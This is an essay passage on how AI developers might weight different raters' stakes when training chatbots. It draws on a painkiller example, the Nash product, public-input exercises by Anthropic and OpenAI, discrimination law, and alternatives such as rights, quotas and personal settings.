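*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) tested what people consider a fair compromise between groups. In one scenario, a health department can reduce the cost of a medical visit for three groups of equal size. One proposal saves the groups $1, $101 and $101, and another saves each group $51. The first has the larger sum of savings (203 against 153), but the second has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201), known as the Nash product. When the sum and the Nash product favoured different proposals, participants strongly preferred the one with the larger Nash product.

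Multiplying the groups' figures also needs no common unit. If one group's figures were ten times as large under every proposal, every product would be too, and the proposals' ranking would stay the same. For the same reason, a group with ten times as much at stake gets no extra influence. Participants in the study were judging other people's savings and waiting times, so their answers do not show that they would accept unequal votes for themselves.

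### Equal votes and equal concern

The painkiller question shows how much the result depends on the rule. As before, 45 of the 50 patients and 380 of the 950 casual users prefer the detailed answer A, and the rest prefer B. The table compares several invented stakes for patients, with a casual user's stake set at 1. Raters are assumed to choose the answer that is better for themselves.

| Rule | Total for A | Total for B | Winner |
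|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 425 | 575 | B |
| Votes in proportion to stakes, with patients at 10 | 830 | 620 | A |
| Votes in proportion to stakes, with patients at 3 | 515 | 585 | B |
| Patients at 3, doubled because they are worse off | 650 | 600 | A |
| 100 points each to spend on all questions: patients spend 20 on this one, casual users 4 | 2,420 | 2,380 | A |
| Patients at 10, plus five teenagers at 50 each whom A endangers | 830 | 870 | B |

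As in the original example, equal concern for everyone's welfare leads to unequal votes. If patients have ten times as much at stake, giving everyone one vote means a patient's loss counts for a tenth as much as an equal loss to a casual user. A patient's welfare counts for more than anyone else's only under the rule that doubles her stake.

A supporter of equal votes can care just as much about the patients. She may doubt that anyone can reliably tell a stake of 3 from a stake of 10, and so prefer a rule whose winner doesn't depend on the difference. Her doubt would be reasonable for a chatbot today, because the available measures are poor. But it would not justify ignoring stakes when the difference is obvious, such as between a patient who might stop breathing and a user who finds long answers dull.

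### Are preferences worth adding up?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should not treat satisfying preferences as an AI system's ultimate goal. People's preferences change, adapt to bad circumstances and depend on what others want. People also use the word "preference" for different things. Users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, yet think that, all things considered, nobody should build one. Adding up how much they would enjoy it would not tell a developer whether they think it should be built.

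Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that raters in RLHF are often not reporting personal preferences. Developers ask them whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, so the raters are judging it against a standard. In that case, the developer should weight raters by their accuracy, not their stakes.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align each AI system with standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant. This could settle the painkiller question without a vote. A good assistant who knows about medicines would give answer A, so the developer would choose it even if most raters disliked it.

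Somebody still has to write the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a relevant interest to negotiate and agree on them, which again raises the question of who takes part and how much each of them counts. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, notes that even nurses and doctors may differ, with nurses emphasising care of the whole person and doctors emphasising diagnosis and treatment. Li also warns that negotiation could deepen existing inequalities, because some communities are better able to organise and express their views. A large patients' charity can send a lawyer to a meeting about painkillers, while people with a rare illness may have no organisation to represent them.

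### A health agency and an AI company

NICE works under laws that Parliament can change, consults the public on its methods, and has to defend its decisions if someone challenges them in court. An AI company usually needs no outside approval for how it weights different people's stakes in training, and the people who lose influence may never find out.

The company can reply that nobody has to use its product. A newspaper doesn't let readers vote on its editorials, and readers who dislike them can buy another paper. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that customers can legitimately pressure a business by leaving. But they think leaving can replace having a say only in large, anonymous groups, and only when a decision doesn't have to reflect people's interests in a complex way. Chatbot users are numerous and anonymous, but medical advice has to fit complicated needs, and a patient whose hospital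 relies on the chatbot can't easily leave.

AI companies have invited the public to comment on how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public participation in technology, asked about 1,000 American adults to help choose rules for a chatbot. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), participants could vote on existing rules or add their own. Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023) reports that the results became 75 principles, which the organisers compared with Anthropic's existing 58. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes how researchers then trained a model on the public's principles.

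Anthropic wanted the participants to be roughly representative of American adults in age, gender, income and location, but did not list disability. A sample like this is a sensible way to find out what Americans in general want, but people with uncommon conditions have little influence on the result, however much they have at stake.

OpenAI held a similar exercise in 2025, after pilot studies in which it asked roughly 1,000 people to review its models' behaviour and proposed rules. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and compared their views with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. It found that they largely agreed with the document, and it changed the document in response to some of the disagreements. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) puts the agreement at 80%.

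According to a summary of the research by the consultancy OwnYourAI, participants from 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices. OpenAI's staff turned the results into guidelines and reviewed them before proposing changes. The company therefore kept the decision and treated the public's views as advice. High average agreement is also a poor guide to the cases where weights would matter, because a small group can strongly disagree with a rule that 80% of people accept.

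In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) wrote *Claude's Constitution* at Anthropic, with contributions from several Claude models and comments from outside reviewers. The document states that its content directly shapes Claude's behaviour. Claude uses the principles during training to criticise and revise its own answers, so Anthropic does not rely on human feedback alone (Fortune, 2026). The people who write such a document may influence the model far more than any rater does, whatever weights the company gives to raters.

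Anthropic has since surveyed far more people. gentic.news' *Anthropic's Claude User Survey Draws 81,000 Responses in One Week* reports nearly 81,000 responses from users. In June, Anthropic (2026) published another survey, of nearly 52,000 Americans. In that survey, 48% put curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI, and 36% put helping people with disabilities among theirs. Job losses were the most common fear, at 64%.

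These surveys are about 50 to 80 times as large as the 2023 exercise, but hopes and fears are harder to turn into training decisions than proposed rules. Someone who hopes that AI will help disabled people has not said whether disabled raters should have more influence. To claim public support for stake-weighting, a company would have to ask the public about it directly, tell respondents which people would lose influence, and publish the weights. Even then, it would only have consulted people unless it let someone outside the company overrule it.

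### What discrimination law might allow

Legislators wrote discrimination law mainly with jobs, services and benefits in mind, so a rater whose judgments get a low weight would first have to show that having less influence over a model is a legal disadvantage. It would probably be easier to complain about what the trained model does, as a hospital patient might under the American rule on disability discrimination.

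A weight that depends openly on disability, age or sex is riskier than one that only correlates with them. If a developer halves the influence of everyone over 70, it treats them differently because of their age. If it gives extra influence to people in severe pain, the weights may still favour one sex or age group on average, but the developer can give a reason that applies to everyone. British law could treat the rule about pain as indirect discrimination, but the developer could try to justify it.

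In Britain, giving disabled raters extra influence would be easier to defend than reducing their influence, because the Equality Act 2010 lets organisations treat disabled people more favourably than others. The Act also lets organisations justify some treatment based openly on age, but a weight based openly on sex would usually need a specific exception. These rules don't settle how a court would view training weights, and a developer that serves many countries would face many different laws.

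### Rules that put no weight on people

A developer can protect people with high stakes without giving anyone a multiplier, for example by limiting harm so that every group stays at or above some baseline. Such a limit is easier to explain than unequal votes, but it can act as a hidden weight.

In many cases, whether an answer harms a group then depends on the baseline. Answer B does not harm pain patients compared with a chatbot that refuses to discuss medication, but it leaves them worse off than a competent pharmacist's advice would. The developer also has to decide which groups to check, because pain patients may do well on average while those with kidney disease get dangerous advice.

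Fixed rights set a minimum that no number of votes can remove. In Christiano's theory, a democratic decision loses its authority if it clearly violates basic rights, even if it only bars one innocent citizen from a single election. A developer could guarantee urgent advice to anyone who describes the symptoms of an overdose, whatever most raters prefer. Christiano keeps the list of rights short because a longer one would be too controversial to count as visibly treating everyone as equals, so many questions fall outside it. Rights can also conflict. For example, a patient's right to information may clash with a child's right to protection, and Manski complains that philosophers rarely say which right should come first.

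Quotas for recruiting raters give some people more weight, just as a multiplier does, though they look simpler. If a developer recruited 250 pain patients and 750 casual users, and each group kept the same opinions, answer A would win by 525 to 475. Counting each patient among the original 1,000 raters about 6.3 times would have the same effect, so the developer still has to justify the number 250. Quotas also fix in advance which differences between people matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises this worry about reserving seats in parliament for language groups, since some citizens may no longer care much about language.

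Personal settings avoid more of the conflict, because two users can get different answers. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle supports these settings when a choice affects only the person making it, since nobody else has a stake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention assistants that already let users switch between modes. A pain patient could turn on detailed medical advice and a worried parent could leave it off, without the developer having to compare their stakes.

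The developer would still have to limit what users can turn on, because a teenager may be using a parent's account. It would also have to choose the default. Someone who started taking a strong painkiller yesterday may never have opened the settings menu, so she would get whichever answer the developer picked for people like her.
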